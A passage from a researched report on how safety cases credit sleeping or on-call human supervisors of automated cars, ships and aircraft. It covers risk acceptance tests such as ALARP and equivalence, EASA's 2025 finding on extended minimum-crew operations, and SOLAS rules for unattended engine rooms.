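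In theory, the safety driver was a stronger barrier than any sleeping officer because she was awake, within reach of the controls and responsible for active supervision, which means watching continuously. A safety case that credits a safety driver therefore needs more than a job description as evidence that the driver is actually watching.

In a 2019 paper on public road testing, the safety researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk argued that the tester should show that the driver stays alert and reacts in time, that the driver can manage the failure, and that the car fails in ways a human can realistically catch. They also warned that supervision becomes harder as the software improves. To use invented numbers, suppose a car fails dangerously once in 100 hours and the driver misses 1% of the failures. That leads to one accident in 10,000 hours. If better software fails only once in 1,000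 hours but the bored driver now misses 20% of the failures, there is one accident in 5,000 hours, which is twice the original rate.

An officer asleep in a cabin cannot get bored with keeping watch, but may get out of practice if better software wakes them less often. An analyst should therefore not assume that improving the software leaves the officer's failure rate unchanged.

An older approach models the driver and the vehicle together. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a convoy in which each driver had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In their model, fatigue grows with time in the vehicle and difficult terrain, and it lengthens the driver's reaction time, which increases the stopping distance. A program then searches for combinations that break the safety rule.

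No experiment had shown how the factors combine, so Shaikh and Krishnan had the program try several candidate formulas. If the vehicle stays safe under all of them, the conclusion does not depend on which one is right. For a sleeping operator, an analyst could try several formulas for how sleep loss, deep sleep and the time of night combine. But the program covers only the formulas and the number of steps it is given, and Shaikh and Krishnan did not test their model of the driver against real behavior.

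### How much credit the sleeper still needs

With a good enough fallback, the sleeper may need no credit at all. The comparison with an awake officer used a failure probability of 0.0232 for that officer. To match it, the unattended bridge needs

w ≤ 0.0232 / (q × f)

The table gives the highest failure probability the person on call could have, assuming for now that every failure of the automation triggers the alarm.

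| Fallback fails (f) | Automation fails in 5% of encounters | Automation fails in 20% | Automation always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (no fallback) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.023 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.046 |
| 1 time in 10 | No credit needed | No credit needed | 0.23 |
| 1 time in 50 | No credit needed | No credit needed | No credit needed |

Even if the automation fails in 20% of encounters, a fallback that works nine times out of ten would be enough without the master. The last column covers a blackout, and the low values of f there are hard to achieve because a fallback that needs thrusters or computers would also fail. The ship can then only drift, and f depends on the traffic and the distance to shore.

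Silent failures set a limit that no fallback can remove. A failure that the system does not notice neither wakes the master nor stops the ship. If u is again the share of such failures and s the chance that a person who gets the alarm fails, the chance that neither the person nor the fallback prevents the accident is

u + (1 − u) × s × f

With u at 5%, s at 0.56 and f at 0.1, the result is about 0.10, and half of it comes from silent failures. A perfect fallback would only reduce it to 0.05. Adding a second, independent way of detecting trouble would improve both barriers.

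Even when the safety case doesn't rely on the sleeping operator to avoid the accident, somebody has to end the fallback. A car that has stopped under Regulation 157 does not move again without manual input, and the San Francisco taxis stood in the street until employees arrived. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect the operator of a ship drifting with idle thrusters to act again within a short time. On an empty ocean, though, the master may have hours, enough to sleep through a first alarm, wake to a later one and let the grogginess pass.

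Having someone on call also keeps the fallback from being used too often. If a ship has 50 alarms a year and the master fails to answer 13% of them, the ship stops six or seven times, compared with 50 if nobody were on call. Each stop costs money and leaves the ship unable to maneuver for a while. A company tired of needless stops may lengthen the timer or switch it off, as the Danio's crew did with their watch alarm.

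## The criteria for calling the arrangement acceptable

An analyst who has estimated how often the automation, the person on call and the fallback will all fail can work out how often to expect an accident. There are four main tests for deciding whether that is rare enough, and an arrangement that relies on a sleeping officer can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What the applicant must show | What this means for a sleeping officer |
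|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | The risk is below a fixed number | The applicant needs a figure for how often the officer fails |
| ALARP | Any further reduction would cost disproportionately much | The applicant must look for affordable ways to help the officer or to manage without one |
| Equivalent level of safety | The new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one | The applicant needs figures for the sleeping officer and for the awake officer on today's ships |
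| Fixed rule | The ship complies | If the rule requires an officer on the bridge, no calculation helps |

### Where the limits come from

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. He wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces today's three regions of risk to a 1992 HSE document. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. In between, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The absolute limit is therefore the upper boundary of the ALARP region, and an applicant who meets it still has to show that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable.

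IMO adapted its limits on individual risk from HSE's, according to *A methodology to define risk matrices* by Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues. Their study of an autonomous river barge treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for people who work with the ship, and one below one in a million as negligible. For outsiders, such as people in other boats, they use stricter Belgian limits of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

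These limits apply to one person's risk over a year, so they restrict a moving ship very little, because its danger is spread over many people who each meet it briefly. Someone who met the barge every day would be close to it for less than two minutes at a time, or about 0.1% of the year. Even the strict Belgian limit would then allow one fatal accident in about 115 years of operation.

Bolbot and colleagues therefore also calculate a limit for society as a whole. They multiply the number of workplace deaths per billion dollars of economic output by the barge's revenue, and treat ten times the result as intolerable. For a barge with annual revenue of about $612,000, the limit is one death in about 820 years of operation. This limit is stricter, but it would allow twice as many deaths for a barge with twice the revenue.

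### Formal Safety Assessment and the cost of saving a life

In shipping, ALARP is part of Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), IMO's procedure for evaluating new rules. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* describes FSA as partly a response to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The United Kingdom proposed FSA to IMO in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, an association of the companies that inspect and certify ships.

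IMO uses the results to write rules for many ships, so a company seeking approval for one ship can borrow the criteria but has to do its own risk assessment.

In the ALARP region, the main criterion is the cost of averting a death:

gross cost per death averted = cost of the measure / number of deaths it averts

A safety measure is worth taking if its cost per death averted is below a threshold. The threshold was $3 million for many years. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed raising it to $8.7 million, which would justify many more measures.

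A net version of the formula subtracts any economic benefit from the cost. The guidelines recommend starting with the gross version, because analysts could favor a measure by counting more of its economic benefits. With an empty bridge, the saved working hours could outweigh almost any safety cost. Germany and IACS also point out that ranking measures by cost per death averted favors those that reduce the risk only slightly. For example, a slightly louder cabin alarm could rank above a fallback that prevents far more accidents.

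### RBAT's matrix

RBAT applies ALARP without estimating how often anything fails. The analyst combines three ratings:

- **Exposure** is how often the ship meets the danger. It is low if this happens on no more than one voyage in 100, medium up to one in ten, and high above that. For lasting conditions such as poor visibility, the limits are 1% and 10% of operating time.
- **Severity** is the worst credible outcome, from a single minor injury to several deaths.
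- **Effectiveness** is the total credit for the barriers, from Low to Extremely high.

Each exposure level has its own risk matrix, in which severity and effectiveness determine whether the risk is high, medium or low. The designer must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. A medium risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which Kvinnesland and colleagues interpret as taking every cost-effective measure. A low risk needs no further reduction.

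Operating restrictions can make an accident less severe. In one example, a five-knot speed limit in harbor means that a collision with another ship would probably injure people rather than kill them, though a collision with a rowing boat could still kill several. Slowing down at night would give a sleeping master more time to respond, but would not necessarily make hitting a fishing boat less deadly.

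Exposure does not depend on the quality of the software. A ship that meets small boats on one voyage in 20 has medium exposure whether its software misses one boat in ten or one in a million. In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie count it as a strength that the assessment uses no failure frequency. But without one, the result cannot be compared with an absolute limit, and better software does not count unless the designer makes a separate case for it.

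For failures that do not involve software control, Kvinnesland and colleagues allow an ordinary risk matrix based on frequencies. In this matrix, a failure that could kill one person is high risk if it happens at least once in 100 years, medium risk down to once in 10,000 years, and low risk below that.

Most ships have few independent barriers, so Kvinnesland and colleagues expect many risks to be medium. In their example of a ship with no valid voyage plan, the risk is medium even though effectiveness is high. Replacing the operator ashore with a sleeping officer reduces effectiveness, so the risk would be medium at best.

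The analyst should then compare a medium risk with the risk from the same failure on a ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the medium risk may be acceptable. In practice, RBAT may therefore often be an equivalence test whose result depends on what the analyst thinks a normal crew would do.

### From a whole ship to a single function

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes how companies use HSE's targets. One easy mistake is to compare the risk from a single failure with a limit meant for all hazards together. A ship could have 20 dangerous functions that each meet the limit, while its total risk is far above it.

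Bolbot and colleagues divide the limit by ten to set a limit for each function, a step they take from aviation. They assume that a ship has at most ten functions whose failure could kill someone. For the barge, each function may then cause at most one death in about 8,200 years. If there were 20 such functions, the limit would be one death in about 16,400 years. They call the factor of ten an important limitation of their method.

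Equal shares are also a poor fit for a sleeping officer, who may be the backup for navigation, steering and the power supply at once. If the officer is hard to wake, the risk from all three rises. An analyst who assesses each function separately should at least use the same failure probability for the officer in each assessment and then add up the results.

Germany and IACS proposed a simpler approach for studies of a single type of accident, such as fire. The analyst would skip the overall limit and look for cost-effective measures. This avoids dividing the limit, but the study can no longer show that the whole ship is safe enough.

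The tolerable failure rate depends heavily on the choice of matrix. Bolbot and colleagues compared three matrices for a failure of the barge's collision avoidance that could kill one person. The tolerable rate was one failure in 100,000 years under their own matrix, about one in 200 years under another, and about one in 20 years under the most lenient. The matrices came from different applications, which explains some of the gap. Bolbot and colleagues prefer the strictest result because it seems intuitively right for such an important function, which is a sensible reason but not really evidence.

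Rajabally and Wylie report that Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, provides scales for frequency and severity but lets the national authority decide what is acceptable. The American Bureau of Shipping, another certifier, assumes that risk rises as human supervision becomes less frequent, so it would presumably put a ship whose officer comes only when called in a higher category than one with an officer on watch.

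### Equivalence and fixed rules

Equivalence is a familiar test for designs that depart from the usual requirements. For example, under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, an applicant must provide an engineering analysis for an unusual design of machinery or lifesaving equipment. IMO's *Revised guidelines on alternative design and arrangements for SOLAS* (2019) set out that analysis. The guidelines do not cover the rules on keeping a lookout, so a company that wants to leave the bridge empty cannot use them to avoid those rules.

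Rajabally and Wylie explain that equivalence is widely used for autonomous ships because the existing rules were written for people to read and follow, and cannot simply be applied to a machine. They consider equivalence less demanding than ALARP but potentially more ambiguous and harder to prove. The applicant can stop once the new ship is as safe as the old one, even if a cheap improvement is available, but needs good figures for both ships to prove it. The B ZERO risk analysis and the eMCO study both rely on such comparisons.

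A fixed rule requires no figures. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) found four rules that are obstacles to leaving the bridge empty. Two are in the international collision regulations and concern the crew's responsibility and the duty to keep a lookout. The other two concern watchkeeping and the size of the crew. Øie and colleagues are inconsistent about the crew-size rule, since they also write that a ship with a competent crew would comply with the chapter of SOLAS that contains it.

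Whoever wants an exemption or a new rule has to justify it. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a fixed rule, and nobody can pass by choosing a convenient probability. But a fixed rule can also forbid a safer arrangement, and compliance does not guarantee that the person will be able to do the job. When the Danio ran aground, the officer on the bridge was asleep.

### Getting the operator to the bridge

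Øie and colleagues at DNV GL (now DNV) wrote their study for EMSA. They considered a short-route passenger ferry, a short-sea container ship and an ocean-going bulk carrier. Each had qualified operators on board, periods with nobody on the bridge, and no control center ashore. Industry experts spent two days identifying hazards, and the team then built fault trees for collision and for loss of stability.

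One of the main risks they found was that the operator would reach the bridge too late or not at all. They grouped their proposed measures into four "risk control options", one of which is to ensure that operators are "capable of mustering at the bridge when required". Its main measures are:

- a reliable portable alarm that operators always carry, with a good signal everywhere they go and enough sound and light to be noticed
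- a clear indication of how serious each alarm is, and a limit on the number of alarms
- alarms that sound earlier when the operator is farther from the bridge
- a call to the off-duty operator if the operator on duty does not respond
- rules for when an operator must be on or near the bridge, based on things like traffic, weather, water depth and faults in the automation
- a plan for when one of the two bridge operators is unfit for duty.

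The measures seem designed for someone who is awake and working elsewhere on the ship. Øie and colleagues suggest attaching the alarm to the operator's work clothes, such as a boiler suit, which a sleeping operator would not be wearing. They mention sleep as a reason the off-duty operator might fail as a backup. Their idea of adjusting the alarm for distance could easily be extended to allow time for waking up when the operator is in bed.

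Øie and colleagues do not estimate what these measures would cost or how much they would reduce the risk. Their fault trees contain no probabilities, so the reduction cannot be calculated from them. In FSA terms, they identified the options but did not carry out the cost-benefit step. An applicant can use the list to find possible measures, but not to show which are worth the cost.

### One officer, four tests

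The ship with the empty bridge can illustrate how the tests differ. The example uses these assumptions:

- While the bridge is empty, the ship is on course to hit a small boat once in 500 years of operation, and a collision would kill one person.
- The software fails in 5% of these encounters, and the alarm always sounds when it does.
- The master is asleep, has eight minutes to respond, and fails 56% of the time.
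- On a conventional ship, the awake officer fails 2.32% of the time.
- The authority tolerates one death in 1,000 years of operation for the whole ship and allots a tenth of that to this type of failure, which makes the limit one in 10,000. It considers anything below one in a million negligible.

The expected number of deaths per year is

1/500 × 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.000056

or one death in about 18,000 years.

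The arrangement meets the absolute limit, but the master contributes little to that result. If the master never woke up, there would be one death in 10,000 years, which is exactly the limit. The result also depends on how the authority divides the risk. If it allowed for 20 dangerous functions instead of ten, the limit would be one death in 20,000 years, and the arrangement would fail with the same master.

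**ALARP.** The risk is in the middle region, so the company has to look for cost-effective measures. One that Øie and colleagues list under another option is a fallback that starts if the operator does not respond within a set time. Suppose it costs $8,000 over 25 years and works nine times out of ten. It would avert 0.0000504 deaths a year, so the cost per death averted is

$8,000 / (25 × 0.0000504) ≈ $6.3 million

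If the threshold is $8.7 million, the company must install the fallback, and the arrangement fails without it. The arrangement passes under the old threshold of $3 million because the fallback is then too expensive to require.

The company should also consider keeping an officer awake on the bridge. That would avert about 0.000054 deaths a year, which is worth about $470 a year at the higher threshold. An officer would cost far more than that, even if preventing other accidents made the benefit ten times as large, so on these numbers ALARP would not require anyone to stay awake.

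To meet the criterion of an equivalent level of safety, the ship must cause no more deaths than a conventional ship, which causes 1/500 × 0.0232 = 0.000046 a year. The ship with the sleeping master causes about 20% more, so it fails. With the fallback, it would cause about an eighth as many deaths as the conventional ship and would pass.

**Fixed rule.** If the rule requires an officer on the bridge, the arrangement fails with or without the fallback.

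| Test | Without the fallback | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Pass | Pass |
| ALARP, $8.7 million threshold | Fail | Pass, unless another cost-effective measure is available |
| ALARP, $3 million threshold | Pass, unless another cost-effective measure is available | Pass, unless another cost-effective measure is available |
| Equivalent level of safety | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed rule | Fail | Fail |

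### Which crew to compare with

The equivalence test assumed that the officer on the conventional ship was awake, as the rules require, but some officers fall asleep on watch. If that happened in one encounter out of 200, and nothing woke the officer in time, the conventional ship would be as dangerous as the one with the sleeping master. If it happened more often, the conventional ship would be more dangerous.

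The argument for using the real crew is that an authority should care about the accidents that actually happen. Rajabally and Wylie cite EMSA figures in which human behavior influenced 81% of the contributing factors in accidents between 2014 and 2021. But the figures leave out accidents that people prevented, so they do not show how reliable an ordinary crew is.

The case for using the crew that the rules describe is that a company should not benefit from breaking the rules. If a company overworks its officers until they doze off, its conventional ships become more dangerous, and an empty bridge looks better by comparison. But pretending that officers are always awake does not make today's ships safer, and could delay a real improvement.

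Whichever crew the analyst chooses, the same assumptions should apply to both ships. If the conventional ship has a tired officer and a watch alarm that is switched off, the new ship should also have a tired master and a cabin alarm that is sometimes off. If the cabin alarm is off one night in ten, the master fails about 60% of the time instead of 56%, and the two ships are equal when the conventional officer is asleep in about one encounter in 140.

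The fairest comparison is probably with a real crew on a conventional ship that has taken the obvious precautions, such as switching on the watch alarm and posting a lookout at night. Otherwise, an empty bridge would be credited with an improvement that the crew could have made themselves. The Danio, for example, already had a working alarm that its crew could have switched on with a key.

### Whether missing evidence should count against the newcomer

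The 56% in the example is a rough illustration. This uncertainty does not affect whether the ship meets the absolute limit, because it does so even if the master never wakes. It does matter for equivalence without the fallback, where the verdict changes if the true figure is below 46%.

One view is that this uncertainty should count against the applicant, who is introducing the new risk. Bolbot and colleagues report that the IMO recommends limits ten times stricter for novel designs. Germany and IACS also wanted analysts to pay special attention to very rare catastrophes rather than discard them for lack of historical data.

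Bolbot and colleagues reject the stricter limits for their barge because equivalence only requires a new ship to be as safe as an old one. Germany and IACS warn that the evidence about old ships is incomplete because accidents are underreported, and suggest that risk models should normally give a higher risk than the historical data. If a company needs operating data to get permission but needs permission to collect the data, no new arrangement can qualify.

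The criteria should depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Showing with 95% confidence that the software fails in no more than 5% of encounters would require 59 encounters in a row without a failure. At one encounter in 500 years, that would take nearly 30,000 years of operation. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from simulations and staged trials, and it would be unreasonable to reject the ship for lacking a record at sea.

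Evidence about the master is much easier to collect. A company could wake masters on its existing ships, with another officer on watch, and have them deal with a simulated encounter on a separate display. Five successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 46%, and a master who fails 56% of the time would have about a 2% chance of succeeding all five times. Five exercises would not cover every master or the worst nights. But a company that has not done even these has little excuse, and the authority should count the missing evidence against it.

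## How aviation and shipping regulators have ruled on sleeping crew

In June 2025, a study for the European regulator EASA concluded that nobody can currently show extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot rests during cruise while the other flies, to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. For decades, shipping rules have let a ship's duty engineer sleep, but they still require an officer on the bridge.

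### What the manufacturers proposed

Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO, according to the news site Travel Tomorrow, and flights might have started in 2027 or 2028. Long-haul flights now carry three or four pilots, who take turns resting. Under eMCO, two pilots could fly the same route and rest one at a time. In The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*, Airbus says pilots would get "a better balance between working and resting time". Airlines might save on salaries, but Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless the European Union also relaxes its limits on pilots' duty hours. They found no sign that it plans to.

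EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial airplane with more than nine passenger seats. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the plan for changing those rules, set several conditions. Only specially certified aircraft could fly with one pilot at the controls. Pilots would need extra qualifications and mental health screening, and there would have to be an arrangement for toilet breaks. The crew should also be able to return to two-pilot flying at any time, "except in case of pilot incapacitation", which is when a flight most needs its second pilot.

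EASA commissioned the safety study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace center NLR, with its German counterpart DLR. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organizations consulted, along with pilot and airline associations. The subject proved "very sensitive", and in September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website. It later decided that they should not take part in public events.

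### Twenty-five scenarios

The researchers first described how two pilots now share the work of coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path, and dealing with emergencies. They then went through 25 scenarios and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots, and the two simulator experiments.

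| Scenario | What changes when one pilot is asleep |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects and the speed changes | The pilot at the controls has to diagnose the problem and react at once, with nobody to check the diagnosis |
| Another aircraft is on a collision course | The autopilot is expected to avoid it automatically, which may startle a pilot who is alone |
| Fuel is leaking | One person has to find the leak and plan a landing |
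| The aircraft hits severe turbulence | The pilot at the controls must already be strapped in, and so cannot stand up during the whole segment |
| A passenger becomes violent | The sleeping pilot may be unable to reach the cockpit |

Rutten and colleagues judged equivalence scenario by scenario, without calculating an accident rate for either arrangement, so anything the second pilot now does needs a replacement that works at least as well. This is demanding because it leaves no room for trade-offs. If eMCO gave pilots more sleep and they landed more safely as a result, that might compensate for a weakness in cruise. But the study could not establish whether pilots would be better rested, so there was no such benefit to count.

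The hardest case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before lack of oxygen leaves them unable to act effectively. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can do this in 15 seconds. In one of the smoke alarm experiments, waking from the deepest sleep took 79 seconds, although that alarm was fairly quiet. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, suggest that the pilot may have to sleep with the mask on. They would also require the aircraft to be able to descend to breathable air without help from either pilot, as some aircraft already can.

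### If the pilot at the controls collapses

Pilots rarely collapse in flight. Roelen and colleagues cite one estimate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. They also give a range for sudden and complete incapacitation in each age group. The lower figure is based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the upper one on hospital admissions, with an adjustment because pilots are healthier than average.

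| Pilot's age | Lower estimate, per million hours | Upper estimate, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 45–54 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 55–64 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

If pilots aged 45 to 54 flew a combined million hours alone each year, one would collapse every 2 to 88 years. That range is too wide to be much use in a safety case.

Less dramatic problems are far more common. Roelen and colleagues analyzed answers from 6,300 European pilots, who reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague an average of 0.05 times per year of flying. At roughly 500 flight hours a year, that is about 100 times per million hours, more than 200 times the medical estimate. Some extreme answers inflate the average, and pilots who had experienced such an event may have been more likely to respond. Pilots also use "incapacitation" more broadly than doctors do. Of the 4,161 who described a type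 of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% stomach illness.

The rules on pilots' health assume that a colleague is there to help. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the current "1% rule", the second pilot is assumed to reduce the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has a chance of about one in a million in any hour, and the second pilot is assumed to bring the hourly risk of an accident down to about one in a billion. Nobody knows how much a sleeping second pilot would reduce the risk. Simons and colleagues want a new risk assessment method before any eMCO flights, and write that pilots over 60 could not take part under EASA's existing limits. Simons also worked on the EASA study, so the paper and the study are not independent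 assessments.

### Ninety seconds

A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues use this as the standard for an eMCO monitoring system. The figure comes from a single simulation published in 1971, in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice. This is weak evidence for a certification standard, but the available sensors would have difficulty meeting even a looser one.

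| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Wristbands are inaccurate, and chest electrodes are uncomfortable and react to muscle movement |
| Eye tracking | Sunglasses, changing light and head movements interfere with it |
| Brain activity | It needs electrodes on the head, and electromagnetic fields disturb the signal |
| Use of the controls | A healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods in cruise |
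| Visits by cabin crew | They may miss subtle problems, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew |

A sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may need several minutes to establish that a pilot is asleep or dead. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records Melchor Antunano of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adding, at a workshop in February 2024, that medical sensors designed for use on the ground produce noisier readings in an aircraft. Privacy law and opposition from pilots may also hinder continuous medical monitoring.

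Boeing has a system that displays a message if the crew has not touched certain controls for a set time. Airbus was developing something similar in the early 2000s, but a test on 28 flights showed that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes instead, they would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague would take.

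Even with a perfect sensor, eMCO would not be equivalent to today's cockpit, where the colleague who notices the problem takes over immediately. In eMCO, the system has to wake someone first, and Roelen and colleagues expect that the cockpit could be unoccupied for several minutes. The pilot who arrives may be groggy, and may have to restrain or resuscitate a colleague before looking at the instruments. If the colleague is having a panic attack, it may not be obvious that anything is wrong. The autopilot has to fly the aircraft in the meantime, so it would need to be more robust than is now standard and able to deal with an engine fire by itself.

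### Grogginess, missing cross-checks and toilet breaks

In most of the scenarios, the pilot at the controls has to manage alone until the other pilot has recovered from sleep inertia, which can take up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues could not establish which decisions a newly woken pilot can safely make during that time, and they call for clear guidelines. At the 2024 workshop, Juan Carlos Lozano of the international pilots' federation IFALPA said that one of the two pilots might be a first officer with the minimum experience, and suggested testing that as the worst case. Ney Ricardo Moscati of Embraer asked whether pilots could fall asleep on command.

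While one pilot sleeps, nobody checks the other's work. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague's judgment. Some failures trigger no alarm. If someone on the ground transmits false satellite signals, for instance, the aircraft may display a believable but wrong position, and only an alert pilot will notice. People who check their own work tend to overlook their mistakes, as the pilot in the A350 simulator did when he turned toward a closed airport.

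Pilots need toilet breaks much more often than they collapse. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and an eMCO segment lasts two to two and a half hours. The pilot flying would have to wake the other one about 35 minutes before needing to go, so that the other is fully capable of taking over, and someone with stomach trouble cannot do that. Rutten and colleagues would then treat the pilot at the controls as incapacitated, with only a groggy colleague to take over. Simons and colleagues considered diapers, urine collectors and special diets, and rejected them all as unacceptable or impractical.

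### What EASA concluded, and what it did not

Rutten and colleagues conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated." EASA accepted this, adding that the finding was based on "the current cockpit design." The manufacturers had told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the briefings. They had not supplied the details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work.

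Pilots' associations have claimed more than the study showed. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* carries a statement calling the result "a clear validation" of their concerns. The study supports several of those concerns, but it did not show that eMCO is more dangerous than today's flights. A manufacturer could fairly object that the researchers assessed an existing cockpit with one pilot missing rather than the new one it wants to build, but this objection is weak from companies that were consulted throughout and did not provide the information. The verdict seems right because the applicant has to demonstrate equivalence, but better evidence could change it.

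EASA had begun to slow down before the study was finished. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. The eMCO rulemaking task is now a task on "smart cockpits", which EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists as on hold as of October 31, 2025. EASA wants the new technology proven in normal two-pilot flights before it considers anything else. Manufacturers could use those flights to collect the missing data, because they could measure how often a pilot-monitoring system is wrong while a second pilot is awake. The flights would provide little evidence about waking a sleeping pilot. By December 2026, there was no public sign that EASA had restarted the task.

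The pilots' unions do not want work on eMCO restarted. ALPA, the largest of them, opposes eMCO "in all forms, in all venues" (Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*). ALPA answers the argument that eMCO would reduce fatigue by saying that countries with tired pilots should adopt better rules on rest. The union says that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators have signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. Nobody submitted a paper in favor of eMCO to the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency. ALPA's president credits the pilots' preparation, though EASA's finding a few months earlier probably also discouraged supporters.

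In a September 2026 decision, the US FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. The decision concerns smaller aircraft and pilots who are awake, but it bears on EASA's point about cockpit design. According to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot, when both were flown by one pilot. The FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board and found falsified training records, so cockpit design may not explain the whole difference.

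### The engineer who is allowed to sleep

Ships began to sail with unattended engine rooms in the 1960s. IMO later wrote detailed conditions into the SOLAS convention, in amendments that took effect in 1984. The arrangements must make the ship as safe as one with people in the engine room. This is also an equivalence test, but SOLAS goes on to specify the equipment that a ship needs to pass it:

- The alarm system must reach the engineers' public rooms and at least one engineer's cabin, which a switch selects.
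- If nobody attends to an alarm within a limited time, a second alarm calls the other engineers.
- The bridge also receives an alarm for anything that the officer on watch needs to know about or act on.
- If the alarm system loses its normal power supply, it switches to a standby supply automatically.
- If a fault creates an immediate danger, a safety system shuts down the affected machinery without waiting for anyone. It may stop the ship's main engine only to prevent serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion.

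Classification societies, the companies that inspect and certify ships, add their own requirements and test the equipment, but nobody is required to measure how reliably the engineers wake up.

Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, the engineer responsible for an unattended engine room must be "immediately available and on call". If a call interrupts the engineer's rest, the engineer must get extra rest to make up for it. IMO also recommends an alarm to protect an engineer who goes into the engine room alone, which sounds on the bridge or in the officers' quarters unless the engineer resets it at least every 30 minutes. A ship with an empty bridge could use the same device there, in case the officer who answers an alarm falls asleep again or is taken ill.

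It is hard to say how safe unattended engine rooms have been, because investigators describe individual fires and blackouts, but there seem to be no published accident rates that compare attended and unattended engine rooms on similar ships. Alarm logs from five ships with unattended engine rooms show that engineers on some of them could expect a call on most nights, but not how often they slept through one. Half a century of use is good evidence that the arrangement does not regularly sink ships, but it does little to show that engineers are easy to wake, because the other protections may have made up for those who were not.

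Automatic shutdown can also endanger a ship, even when it protects the machinery. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was sailing through a storm off Norway with too little lubricating oil in its tanks. As the ship rolled, the oil pressure dropped and the diesel generators shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship lost all power and drifted toward the rocks with 1,373 people on board before the crew restarted the engines. Engineers were on duty at the time, so the accident is not evidence about the risks of sleeping crew.

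### Does the bridge have the same protections?

| | Unattended engine room | Airliner under eMCO | Unattended bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is awake on duty | The officer on the bridge | The pilot at the controls | Possibly nobody |
| How the equipment detects trouble | Mostly by checking pressures, temperatures and levels against fixed limits | Through the aircraft's own alerts, plus unproven monitoring of the pilot | Software interprets radar and camera images |
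| What happens before the sleeper arrives | Spare machinery starts, or the faulty machine stops | The pilot at the controls responds, or the autopilot keeps flying | The ship may slow down, turn or stop, if the designers have provided for it |
| Experience so far | Decades of normal use | Simulator experiments | Research projects |

The first difference is that problems are easier to detect in the engine room than on the bridge. A sensor can easily detect that oil pressure has fallen below a limit, whereas software on the bridge has to recognize a fishing boat it may never have encountered before. The engine room therefore probably has far fewer failures that neither wake anyone nor trigger a fallback.

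A delay by the engineer also tends to be less dangerous than a delay by the bridge officer. If the oil pressure falls, the machinery can shut down automatically within seconds, and on the open sea the ship can usually drift until someone repairs it. But if another vessel is close ahead, stopping the engine may not prevent a collision.

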